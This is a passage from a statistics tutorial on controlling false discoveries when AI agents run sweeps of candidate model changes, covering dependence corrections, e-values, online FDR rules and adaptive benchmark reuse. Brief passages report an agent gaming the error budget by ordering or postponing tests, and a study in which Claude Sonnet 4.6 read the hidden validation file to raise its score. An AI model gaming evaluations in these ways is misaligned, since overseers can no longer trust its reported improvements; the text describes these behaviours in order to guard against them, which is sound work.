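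Rare failures also limit what any correction can accept. Under the exact sign test, a candidate that fixes all k of the baseline's failures and causes no new ones has a p-value of 1/2ᵏ. A candidate must therefore fix at least five failures to pass a single test at 0.05, and at least 16 to pass with a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 candidates. If the baseline fails on fewer than 16 of the 1,000 items, even a perfect candidate can't pass the corrected test, so the team should count the baseline's failures before the sweep starts and add harder items if necessary.

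## Tests that share questions, judges and baselines

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that random errors are independent across candidates. In a real sweep, all the candidates answer the same test items, one language model often grades them all, and the team compares them with a single baseline. A single chance error in something they share can therefore produce hundreds of false improvements at once.

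### Why the results move together

Suppose first that each model answers its own random set of items, so the errors in their scores are independent and have the same variance, σ². A candidate's gain is its score minus the baseline's score, so the gain has variance 2σ². The gains of two candidates have only the baseline's error in common, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is

σ² / 2σ² = 1/2.

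If the baseline scores low by chance, every candidate looks better than it is. Testing the baseline on four times as many items would cut the variance of its score to σ²/4 and the correlation between comparisons to 1/5.

Sharing items also correlates the tests, through a different mechanism, and the correlation can again be one half. In the running example, each candidate changes the baseline's result on 200 of the 1,000 items. Two candidates that change the same item must change it in the same direction, because the baseline either passed it or failed it. For two null candidates, the correlation is therefore the share of one candidate's changed items that the other also changes. If the changes fell on items at random, the two would share 40 changed items, a correlation of 0.2. If 400 borderline items were coin tosses for every model and the rest never changed, they would share 100, a correlation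 of 0.5.

A shared judge can raise the correlation further. Suppose the candidates all learn a similar cautious phrasing, which the judge marks too generously on some items and too harshly on others. In the example, the baseline's luck and each candidate's own luck both have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge's errors add another point of luck that all the candidates share, the correlation rises from 1/2 to 2/3. (A judge that systematically rewards the wrong thing is a separate problem, which no correction for dependence can fix.)

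Near-duplicate methods have the highest correlations. Two variants that share 190 of their 200 changed items have a correlation of 0.95, so the second test adds almost no new information. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* points out that including the same method twice still makes Holm's cut-offs stricter.

### What each correction tolerates

Bonferroni and Holm limit the FWER however the tests depend on each other, but they waste power when tests are correlated. If every pair of candidates in the example had a correlation of 0.5, Bonferroni's actual FWER would be about 1.5%, although the team had allowed 5%.

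Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, proved that BH still limits the FDR when tests are dependent, provided the results have "positive regression dependency" on each null candidate's result. Roughly, a better result for a null candidate must not make the other candidates less likely to look good. More exactly, for any event that better results cannot undo, such as "at least ten candidates gain 3 or more points", the probability of the event given a null candidate's result must never fall as that result rises.

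For one-sided tests with approximately normal results, it is enough that no null candidate is negatively correlated with any other candidate. Two real candidates can have any correlation with each other. Benjamini and Yekutieli give comparing many treatments with a single control as an example. The running example also qualifies, at least in the normal approximation, because the number of changed items two candidates share can't be negative.

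Two-sided tests are harder to justify. The same bad luck can push a null candidate's gain far below zero, which makes it more extreme, and shrink a real candidate's positive gain, which makes it less extreme.

A moving baseline can also break the condition. Suppose the team compares candidate A with the original model and then compares candidate B with A. If A scores high by chance, the first gain looks larger and the second looks smaller, so the two gains have a correlation of −1/2. A judge that ranks candidates against each other has a similar effect, because moving one candidate up the ranking moves another down.

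Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of BH that holds under any dependence. It replaces the limit q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m comes from the worst case. If a null candidate's p-value lies between (j − 1)q/m and jq/m, BH can accept it only in a list of at least j candidates, so it adds at most 1/j to the FDP. The p-value falls in each band with probability q/m. Adding up the bands, each null candidate contributes at most q/m times the sum to the expected FDP.

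For 2,000 tests the sum is about 8.2, so a 10% limit becomes 1.2%. In the example, the measured gain needed rises from 3.9 points to about 5.2, and the team finds about 21 real improvements instead of 54. That is a large loss for protection against a pattern that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". A team with a fixed baseline and one-sided tests doesn't need the stricter limit to keep the FDR below 10%.

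### An average that hides bad sweeps

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over many sweeps. The table shows what BH at 10% would do in the example if every pair of candidates had a correlation of 0.5. The random error in the baseline's score would then have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the result would depend almost entirely on that error.

| Baseline's measured score | Chance of a score this low or lower | Real candidates accepted | Null candidates accepted | FDP |
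| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point too high | 84% | 2 or 3 | almost none | near 0% |
| Correct | 50% | 53 | almost none | under 1% |
| 1 point too low | 16% | 91 | 8 | 8% |
| 1.5 points too low | 7% | 98 | 49 | 33% |
| 2 points too low | 2% | 100 | about 450 | 82% |

The FDR, averaged over all sweeps, is about 7%, which is within the limit. Most sweeps have almost no false acceptances, but in about one sweep in 20, most of the acceptances are false. BH makes these bad sweeps worse because its cut-off loosens as the accepted list grows.

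Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found the same pattern in biological data. They simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 10,000 correlated measurements and no real effects, and shuffled the group labels in real datasets. BH at 5% made no false discoveries in more than 95% of the simulated datasets, but in the rest it sometimes falsely flagged as many as a fifth of the measurements. In a real dataset with about 65 substances measured in urine, the worst shuffles produced "significant" differences for about 85% of them.

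People tend to assume that if a method finds hundreds of improvements, they can't all be false. With strongly correlated tests, they can.

Kanduri and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction as a compromise, because it made large batches of false findings rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them. Their comparison exaggerates how often such batches occur, since they deliberately included about 60 datasets in which BH had already gone wrong. They also recommend negative controls, which are data known to contain no effect. In a sweep, the team could enter several fresh runs of the unchanged baseline as if they were candidates. If these runs score 2 points higher than the original baseline run, the original score was too low.

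An even simpler check is to look at the candidates' median gain. It should be near zero if most candidates do nothing, but in the worst row of the table it would be about 2 points. A high median could also mean that most candidates really work, and running the baseline again can help settle the question.

It is better to reduce the correlation in advance by running the baseline four times and averaging the results. If the random error in the baseline's score comes from sampling its answers, this cuts the correlation between gains from 1/2 to 1/5 and the standard error of each gain from 1.4 to 1.1 points. In the example, this takes 3,000 extra item evaluations, compared with 2 million for the sweep.

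### Resampling whole items

The max-T method, also called the Westfall–Young method, limits the FWER and recovers some of the power that Bonferroni wastes. It works as follows:

1. Divide each candidate's measured gain by its standard error to get its test statistic, T.
2. Draw 1,000 items at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for the baseline and every candidate.
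3. For each candidate, calculate the gain on the drawn items, subtract its original gain, and divide by the standard error. Subtracting the original gain makes every candidate behave like a null one.
4. Record the largest of these 2,000 values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and set the cut-off at the value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed.
6. Accept every candidate whose T is above the cut-off. In the step-down version, remove the accepted candidates, recalculate the cut-off for the rest, and continue until no more candidates pass.

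Using the same draw for every candidate preserves the correlations. If the team resampled each candidate's items separately, the tests would look independent and the cut-off would be close to Bonferroni's. If the items are clustered by scenario, the team should draw whole scenarios. The method needs the stored result for every item, but the team doesn't have to rerun any models.

With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of candidates, the cut-off in the example falls from 4.06 standard errors to about 3.66, and the team would find about 21 real improvements instead of 11. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction finds as many, but this guarantee is stronger because it limits the chance of even one false acceptance. With a correlation of 0.2, the team would find only about 13.

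The gain is also small when there are few tests. With nine candidates and a correlation of one half, the cut-off falls only from 2.54 to 2.42 standard errors.

Max-T is more useful when many candidates are near-duplicates. If the 2,000 candidates were really 200 unrelated ideas with ten almost identical variants each, max-T would in effect correct for 200 tests, and the team would find about 26 of the 100 real candidates. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, when tests fall into blocks of related tests like these, the max-T cut-off approaches the best single cut-off for the FWER as the number of tests grows. The proof requires that the blocks are independent and not too large, and that few of the effects are real. A shared baseline links all the blocks, so the result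 doesn't strictly apply to most sweeps.

The original method also assumes that the joint behaviour of the null candidates doesn't depend on which other candidates are real. Later step-down methods avoid this assumption.

Resampling items can't detect luck that affects every item alike. If the baseline came from an unlucky training seed, all the candidates would beat that checkpoint on any set of items, and the advantage would be significant under max-T. A claim about training recipes therefore requires several training runs of both the baseline and the candidates.

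### E-values

Another approach replaces p-values with e-values, which are easier to combine. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is null. A large e-value is evidence that the candidate works.

It helps to think of an e-value as the winnings from a bet. A team starts with $1 and goes through the items on which the candidate and the baseline disagree. It multiplies its money by 1.2 whenever the candidate passes and by 0.8 whenever the baseline does. For a null candidate the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the expected winnings stay at $1. A typical real candidate in the example wins 120 times and loses 80 times, which gives

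1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰ ≈ 56.

A null candidate has at most a 1 in 56 chance of reaching 56, because otherwise its expected winnings would exceed $1. That bound, about 0.018, is much weaker than the p-value of 0.0028 for the same result.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH, a version of BH that limits the FDR under any dependence without a correction like Benjamini and Yekutieli's. The team sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k whose e-value is at least m/(q × k). It then accepts the top k candidates. Here is a case with five candidates and a 10% limit:

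| Rank | e-value | e-value needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

The team accepts four candidates. The third misses its own threshold, but e-BH accepts it because the fourth passes.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a very short proof that e-BH controls the FDR however the e-values depend on each other. If e-BH accepts R candidates, each has an e-value of at least m/(q × R), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Each accepted null candidate adds 1/R to the FDP, so the FDP is at most q/m times the sum of all the null candidates' e-values. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. Each of the m₀ null candidates has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most q × m₀/m.

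This protection also reduces power. With the bet described above, e-BH at 10% would find about 11 real improvements in the running example, no more than Bonferroni. Wang shows that the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is e-BH with a particular conversion from p-values to e-values, so using that conversion would raise the number to 21. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH loses power because its actual FDR is often much lower than its target.

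E-BH therefore offers little for a finished batch of one-sided tests against a fixed baseline. E-values are more useful when evidence arrives in stages, because multiplying the e-values from successive rounds of new data gives another e-value.

### DISCO

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this property to test claims about how models behave. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), they studied searches in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's outputs. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find prompts that make an image model draw cats of a certain colour unusually often.

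The researchers first ran five kinds of search that relied on the searching model's judgement, with no statistical test. They then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Averaged across tasks, the estimated FDRs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method, so even the better searches reported many false patterns.

They next gave each search half of its query budget and used the other half to test the patterns it proposed. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied e-BH with a 10% limit. This brought the FDR to around the target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same total budget. Some estimates stayed above 10%, including one of 19% on the image tasks for the method that asked the model about its own behaviour. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the proposed patterns were not valid, testable claims.

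Part of the power is lost because e-BH needs the family size in advance. If the budget allows for 100 hypotheses but the search tests only 40, the other 60 count as e-values of zero, and every threshold is 2.5 times as high as it would be for a family of 40. The team can't switch to the true count afterwards, because that count may depend on the results. An agent that stopped proposing hypotheses after one lucky result would make the family small exactly when a null hypothesis had a large e-value.

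DISCO, proposed by Madras and colleagues, can use the true count because it limits what the agent learns from the results. In each round, the agent chooses an old or a new hypothesis, and the system tests it on new queries and updates its e-value. In the strict version, the agent sees only how often it has tested each hypothesis and which of a few broad ranges the e-value falls into. It never sees the model's outputs. The system stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. Given those ranges, a null hypothesis's exact e-value is independent of how many other hypotheses the agent goes on to test.

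The guarantee needs a small allowance for null hypotheses that reach 50 by chance. In the experiments, the resulting limit on the FDR held with a probability of about 97%.

DISCO found about 7.1 confirmed patterns per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar search that had to fix the maximum family size in advance found 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's estimated FDR was about 1% or lower, well below the permitted 10%.

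DISCO assumes that the results for one hypothesis reveal nothing about the chance error in another's, which is reasonable when every test uses new queries to a fixed model. Candidates in a sweep of interventions break this assumption when they share 1,000 items and a baseline. DISCO's guarantee for the observed count then no longer applies, but e-BH is still valid if the family size is fixed in advance.

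## Testing candidates as they arrive

A team often can't wait for the complete list of p-values that BH needs. In many automated loops, an accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next candidate, so the team has to decide on each candidate before the next one exists. BH gets stricter when later candidates fail, so it could force the team to withdraw an acceptance that later work already builds on. Bonferroni allows immediate decisions, but only if the team knows in advance how many tests it will run.

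Statisticians call this problem online testing. The team sets the significance level of each test using only the results of earlier tests, and every decision is final.

### Alpha-investing

The simplest online method is alpha-spending. The team starts with an error budget of 0.05 and subtracts the level of every test it runs. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, so by the union bound the FWER is at most 5%. The drawback is that the budget can only shrink.

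In *Alpha-Investing*, Foster and Stine (2008) proposed refilling the budget after each discovery (an accepted candidate). In *Generalized Alpha Investing*, Aharoni and Rosset (2013) set out the rules compactly. Let α be the error limit, W the remaining budget, or "wealth", and α_j the level of test j.

1. Start with W = α(1 − α), which is 0.0475 for a 5% limit.
2. Before each test, choose a level α_j whose charge, α_j/(1 − α_j), is no more than W.
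3. If the p-value is above α_j, reject the candidate and subtract the charge.
4. If the p-value is at or below α_j, accept the candidate, pay no charge, and add a payout of up to α, normally the full 0.05.

With V null candidates among R acceptances, this guarantees that

E(V) / [E(R) + 1 − α] ≤ α.

This is the marginal FDR with 0.95 added to the denominator. The added constant makes the limit achievable when every candidate is null. In that case V equals R, and the inequality reduces to E(V) ≤ 0.05, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%.

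The odd-looking charge makes each test of a null candidate a fair bet. Consider the quantity

A = αR − V + α(1 − α) − W,

which starts at zero. When a null candidate fails, W falls by α_j/(1 − α_j) and A rises by the same amount. This happens with probability 1 − α_j, so it adds α_j on average. When a null candidate passes, A falls by 1, with probability α_j, so the two effects cancel. A real candidate can never lower A. The average of A therefore stays at or above zero, and because W is never negative, the guarantee follows.

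The marginal FDR can hide a lot of variation between sweeps. Suppose half of all sweeps accept one null candidate and nothing else, and the other half accept 99 real ones. The marginal FDR is about 1%, but the FDR is 50%. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two can be very different when results vary this much.

### Ten failures and a discovery

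Alpha-investing lets the team choose the size of each stake. Suppose the team always stakes half its wealth W, so it loses W/2 after a failure.

| Test | Wealth before | Level of the test | Result | Wealth after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | Fails | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | Fails | 0.0119 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | Fails | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.000093 | 0.000046 | Fails | 0.000046 |
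| 11 | 0.000046 | 0.000023 | Passes | 0.0500 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.0244 | | |

After ten failures the wealth is 0.0475/1,024, or 0.000046, and the eleventh test is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests. If the eleventh test yields a discovery, the wealth is fully restored, and the twelfth test is about 1,000 times as lenient as the eleventh and slightly more lenient than the first.

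In the running example, that discovery would probably never come. Only one candidate in 20 works, so if the candidates arrive in random order, the first ten tests all fail in about 77% of sweeps. After ten failures, the team has only about a 2% chance of ever accepting a candidate. In about three sweeps in four, the team would accept none of the 2,000 candidates, even though 100 of them work.

The test levels are much too high. A failed test at level α_j reduces wealth by about α_j, and an acceptance adds 0.05. At a level of 0.001, a real candidate passes about 40% of the time. With 5% of candidates real, the average gain per test is 0.05 × (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.001), or about 0.001, so wealth roughly breaks even at this level. Higher levels lose wealth on average, and the first test in the table used a level 20 times higher. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*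 (2022) derives general conditions under which wealth grows or shrinks on average.

In the same example, the break-even level is the threshold that BH at 5% settled on. In the long run, an online team can't test more leniently than a team that waits for the whole batch. It also needs to stay somewhat below break-even so that an ordinary run of bad luck doesn't use up its error budget.

### What the later rules fix

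*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) points out that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for the FDR itself and introduces LORD (levels based on recent discovery), which replaces the free choice of stakes with a fixed schedule. The team chooses a sequence γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that adds up to 1 and uses it to spend each payout gradually, according to how many tests have passed since the discovery that earned it.

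LORD++ is a more generous version from Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*. If w₀ is the starting wealth and τ₁, τ₂, … are the times of past discoveries, the level of test t is

α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_{t−τ₁} + α(γ_{t−τ₂} + γ_{t−τ₃} + …).

The team receives only α − w₀ for its first discovery because it has already received w₀. It receives the full α for each later discovery, whereas the original LORD gave α − w₀ every time. The levels therefore never add up to more than α times the number of discoveries. Their sum estimates the number of false discoveries, which is why *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review, calls LORD++ the online analogue of BH.

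With a commonly used γ sequence and w₀ = 0.025, LORD's first test has a level of 0.0013, far stricter than the 0.023 in the table. But its level falls slowly and is still about 0.00001 after 100 straight failures, while halving the wealth each time would leave a level below 10⁻³¹.

LORD++ deducts from the budget for every test as if the candidate were null, which wastes budget if many are real. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic, Wainwright and Jordan, 2018) estimates the share of null candidates as it goes. With its parameter λ set at 0.5, it deducts nothing for a p-value below 0.5 and twice the test's level for a p-value above it. Null candidates fall on each side equally often, so they use the same amount of budget on average as under LORD++, while real candidates use almost none. The budget would go about twice as far if half the candidates were real, but only about 5% further in the running example.

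Harmful candidates cause the opposite problem because their p-values cluster near 1, so SAFFRON deducts double from the error budget for nearly all of them. *ADDIS* (2019) describes a rule that discards p-values above a second threshold without any deduction and rescales the rest. With that threshold at 0.5, the team would discard about 99.8% of candidates that raise the failure rate by 4 points. The paper reports much higher power when there are many harmful candidates and rarely any loss when there are none. This could help a safety team if a large share of proposed interventions backfire.

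These rules guarantee the FDR only under restrictions on dependence. The usual proofs require each null p-value to be independent of all the others, although *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence between nearby tests. The e-LOND rule, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), allows any dependence. It accepts test t if the e-value is at least 1/α_t, where

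α_t = α × γ_t × (earlier acceptances + 1).

The proof works like the one for e-BH. An accepted null candidate adds at most 1/(earlier acceptances + 1) to the FDP, which is at most αγ_t times the candidate's e-value. Test t therefore adds at most αγ_t to the FDR, and these amounts sum to at most α. *e-GAI* (2025) provides e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON.

When agents work in parallel, one may start a test while four others are still running. Zrnic and colleagues developed asynchronous versions in which the level of a new test depends only on the results of finished tests. The team deducts each unfinished test from its error budget as if the test will find nothing, then adds any budget gained from a discovery when the result arrives. For results that arrive in groups, such as one batch a night, other versions run BH within each batch at a level set by the earlier batches.

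| Rule | Main change | Guarantee and conditions | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha-investing | Discoveries refill the budget | Marginal FDR, if each null p-value is valid given past decisions | Can vanish after a few failures if stakes are large |
| LORD and LORD++ | Payouts spread over later tests | Marginal FDR as above; FDR if null p-values are also independent | Highest just after a discovery; low if real candidates are rare |
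| SAFFRON | Charges only for large p-values | As for LORD++ | Higher than LORD++ if many candidates are real |
| ADDIS | Discards the largest p-values | As for LORD++, with a condition on how null p-values are distributed | Higher if many candidates are harmful |
| e-LOND | Uses e-values | FDR under any dependence between valid e-values | Usually lower, because e-values demand stronger evidence |
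| Asynchronous and batch versions | Use only finished results | As for the rule they adapt | Asynchronous versions lose a little because payouts arrive late |

### Exhausted and inflated budgets

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call the collapse after a run of failures "alpha-death". LORD postpones it but can't prevent it when real candidates are rare. Long runs without a discovery are normal in sweeps because ideas get worse as the baseline improves. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that the significance levels stay away from zero only as long as discoveries keep coming.

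The same researchers use "piggybacking" for the opposite failure, in which easy discoveries make it easier for weak claims to be accepted later. Suppose the agents first submit ten variants of a method already known to work. Under alpha-investing, the wealth rises to about 0.55, enough for ten more failed tests at the uncorrected level of 0.05. If those ten tests are of new candidates from the running example, about half of the new acceptances will be null. The limit on the whole list still holds. As with BH, the remedy is to put known methods in a separate family. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues also define a "decaying memory" FDR that gives old discoveries less weight.

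An agent that understands the budget can exploit it by submitting sure wins first and saving its weakest idea for when the budget is fullest. Testing the most promising ideas first is still sensible, and it preserves the guarantee as long as the agent ranks them before seeing any results on the data used to test them. The team should log the order before scoring, and the scoring software should set the level, so that an agent can't postpone a test after privately looking at its result.

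### Stopping a test early

Online rules correct for the number of tests, but not for agents that stop a test as soon as its result looks good. An anytime-valid test allows early stopping, because its error rate holds however often someone checks the result. The betting e-value from the previous section has this property, because bets on a null candidate have at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20.

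Lindon, a researcher at Netflix, argues for these tests in an article for ERCIM News. Netflix releases new software to a small random group of devices first and monitors up to hundreds of metrics at once. It needs to stop a bad release immediately, so it can't wait for a fixed sample size. Lindon argues that agents recreate the same difficulties when they repeatedly diagnose a failed release, write a fix and run another trial. Lindon recommends anytime-valid tests within each experiment and online FDR control across experiments. A false discovery does more damage in such a loop than in a published list because it also influences the agent's next hypotheses. The article doesn't include measurements of how often this happens.

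*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested an anytime-valid rule on language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts. The rule runs the current and proposed prompts on the same items. It starts with $1, bets half its current wealth on each item where the results differ, and accepts the new prompt if its wealth reaches $20. The paper compared this rule with a "greedy" one that accepted any prompt with a higher score on 40 reused items.

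In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would raise accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The greedy rule and PACE both accepted its removal, but 30–42% of the greedy rule's acceptances were false, compared with none of PACE's. In a second experiment, where no large improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were false, while PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from using any statistical test.

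The planted improvement was enormous, and the same settings would work badly for small gains. A real candidate in the running example wins 60% of the disagreements. Betting half the wealth each time multiplies it by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss, so its logarithm changes on average by

0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.03

per disagreement. The wealth tends to shrink even though the candidate works, and only about 40% of real candidates would pass within 1,000 items. Betting 20% would raise that to about 75%, compared with 88% for the fixed test. The bet has to match the size of the gain the team hopes to detect.

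ZayxShawn tried adding an online FDR correction and dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement. PACE therefore limits the error for each candidate but not for the whole run, as the paper acknowledges. That matters little with a few dozen candidates, but the default settings would accept roughly 80 of the 1,900 null candidates in the example.

### Several tests of one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a series of different experiments on one hypothesis. In its system, POPPER, one agent designs an experiment and another runs it and reports a p-value. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier experiments. With a 10% error limit, it stops and declares the hypothesis supported when the product reaches 10.

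One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. Each p-value was converted to an e-value using e = 0.5/√p, and the e-values were multiplied together. The first experiment had a p-value of 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.8, which is what the formula gives if the third experiment counts as a p-value of 1.

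Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data to remove any real effect. Their method's error rates on three sets of hypotheses were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, close to or below the 10% limit. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values that doesn't allow optional stopping, had error rates of 17% to 31%.

The error rate also depended on the quality of the agents. The rate rose to 30% and 34% on the two genetics tasks without a check that each experiment was relevant to the hypothesis. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 78% on one of those tasks. Multiplying e-values gives a valid result only if each experiment is valid. POPPER limits the error for one hypothesis at a time, so a team testing thousands of hypotheses would still need an online rule.

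### Limits over a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the chance of even one false acceptance over an agent's lifetime. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and use alpha-spending. One of their schedules gives the k-th test a level of

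α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the overall limit. These levels add up to δ even if the tests never end, so the union bound applies, but they fall quickly. With a 5% limit, the 45th test is already stricter than Bonferroni for 2,000 tests. In the running example this schedule would find about two of the 100 real improvements on average, compared with 11 for Bonferroni.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. When the program accepted any change that looked better on eight trial problems, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the statistical test, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the test required about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at 0.05 with no correction across tests also produced no false acceptances and took fewer evaluations,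 so this experiment supports testing but not the lifetime limit.

In a second set of simulations, the lifetime limit cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the runs ended with worse performance because the program missed more real improvements. The limit is therefore a poor choice for a stack of small changes, though it can be reasonable for a safeguard.

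*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of bad acceptances. Its method, TRUST, combines a betting test with an e-value version of LORD. Before each test, a language model decides how much of the budget to stake. Poor judgement by the model can reduce power but doesn't break the guarantee.

They compared five rules on three benchmarks with two language models, using 30 rounds and five repetitions for each combination.

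| Rule | Average gain (points) | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

Of the other two rules, both versions of Wu and colleagues' method, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes across all its runs. The greedy rule's false acceptances reduced its final performance surprisingly little, because large real gains outweighed them. TRUST's guarantee is also loose. With the settings used, it ensures only that at most 30% of accepted changes, on average, lose 10 points or more. A safety team would need much tighter settings, which would reduce power.

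Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, addresses a more practical weakness, that an agent can skip the correction. In Sargsyan's system, the code that runs a test also updates the error budget, so no program can do one without the other. Sargsyan wrote the central proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and separately verified that rounding errors can't cause the system to exceed the budget. The abstract refers to the rule as LORD++, but the formula uses the original LORD's smaller reward. The Lean proofs cover the marginal FDR for the rule as it runs, but they cover the full FDR only for levels that don't adapt to earlier results. For adaptive levels, Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's written proof.

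Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them real, with a 5% limit on the FDR. Testing each at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%. The system reduced it to 1.1%, but power fell from 64% to 29%. The FDR was so far below the limit partly because the γ sequence releases only 38% of each reward over the next 10,000 tests and saves the rest for later. A team that knows roughly how long its sweep will last could choose a sequence that releases more of each reward sooner.

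### Valid given everything that came before

All these methods require that if candidate t is null, its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05, at most a 1% chance of being below 0.01, and so on, given everything the agent has seen so far. If the method uses e-values, the e-value of a null candidate must average at most 1 given the same history. e-LOND allows any dependence between e-values, but even it needs this condition when an agent chooses its next candidate after seeing earlier results.

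Sargsyan's own case study shows that LORD can accept unsupported discoveries when the p-values are wrong. The original system compared classifiers with a t-test that treated 30 overlapping data splits as independent. It reported three discoveries out of five hypotheses, all with p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass LORD's strict levels. A valid test on separate data gave those hypotheses p-values between 0.125 and 1. In a simulation with no real effects, the faulty test found a significant difference 37% of the time at the 0.05 level.

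Fresh data meet the condition. If the team freezes a candidate and then draws new items that had no influence on it, earlier results can't bias the test. Running the current baseline on the same new items also removes any luck that raised its score in the test that promoted it. The system that generates candidates must be unable to access the new items. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation file was and rewarded it only for a high validation score, and every working program it wrote read the file. When the operating system blocked access, no program succeeded in reading it.

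ZayxShawn's loop reused its 40 items, so the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of earlier results on later proposals. Gao and colleagues also reuse items and subtract an allowance for the resulting bias, but the user has to guess how large the allowance should be. Wu and colleagues draw new random samples from a fixed pool, so their method supports claims about performance on that pool but not in new situations.

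Sargsyan gives every hypothesis its own part of the validation data, which is the safest approach but needs the most data. The running example would need 2 million different items instead of 1,000. If the team had only 100,000, each candidate would get 50, and the standard error would be 6.3 points, larger than the 4-point gain the team is looking for. Aharoni and Rosset describe a public database that charges researchers for their tests and uses the money to collect more data. A team running a sweep could similarly include the cost of new test items in each agent's budget.

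## Reusing one benchmark throughout an adaptive search

Few teams can obtain new test items for every candidate, so most automated searches reuse one benchmark adaptively. The corrections described so far, including the online FDR rules, don't cover adaptive reuse, even if the team has counted every test.

### How a search accumulates luck

Suppose an agent tries 100 small changes to a model, none of which changes its true accuracy. Each change alters the result on 20 of the 1,000 test items. The agent then combines the ten changes with the best scores. By luck, each of the ten fixes about 14 items and breaks about six, for a measured gain of nearly 0.8 percentage points. If the ten changes affect different items and don't interfere with each other, the combined model shows a gain of about 7.6 points, with a p-value below one in a million.

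A Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests has a cut-off of 0.0005, so the combined model passes easily, although its true gain is zero. The correction assumes that each null candidate has only a small chance of passing. This was true of the first 100 candidates, which the agent chose without seeing any scores, but not of the last one, which it assembled from changes that happened to suit these particular items. Most searches make progress as the agent did, by combining changes that scored well.

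*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more extreme version for competitions with yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The inflation in the vote's score grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n test items. With 1,000 items, 200 random submissions would make the vote look about 60% accurate.

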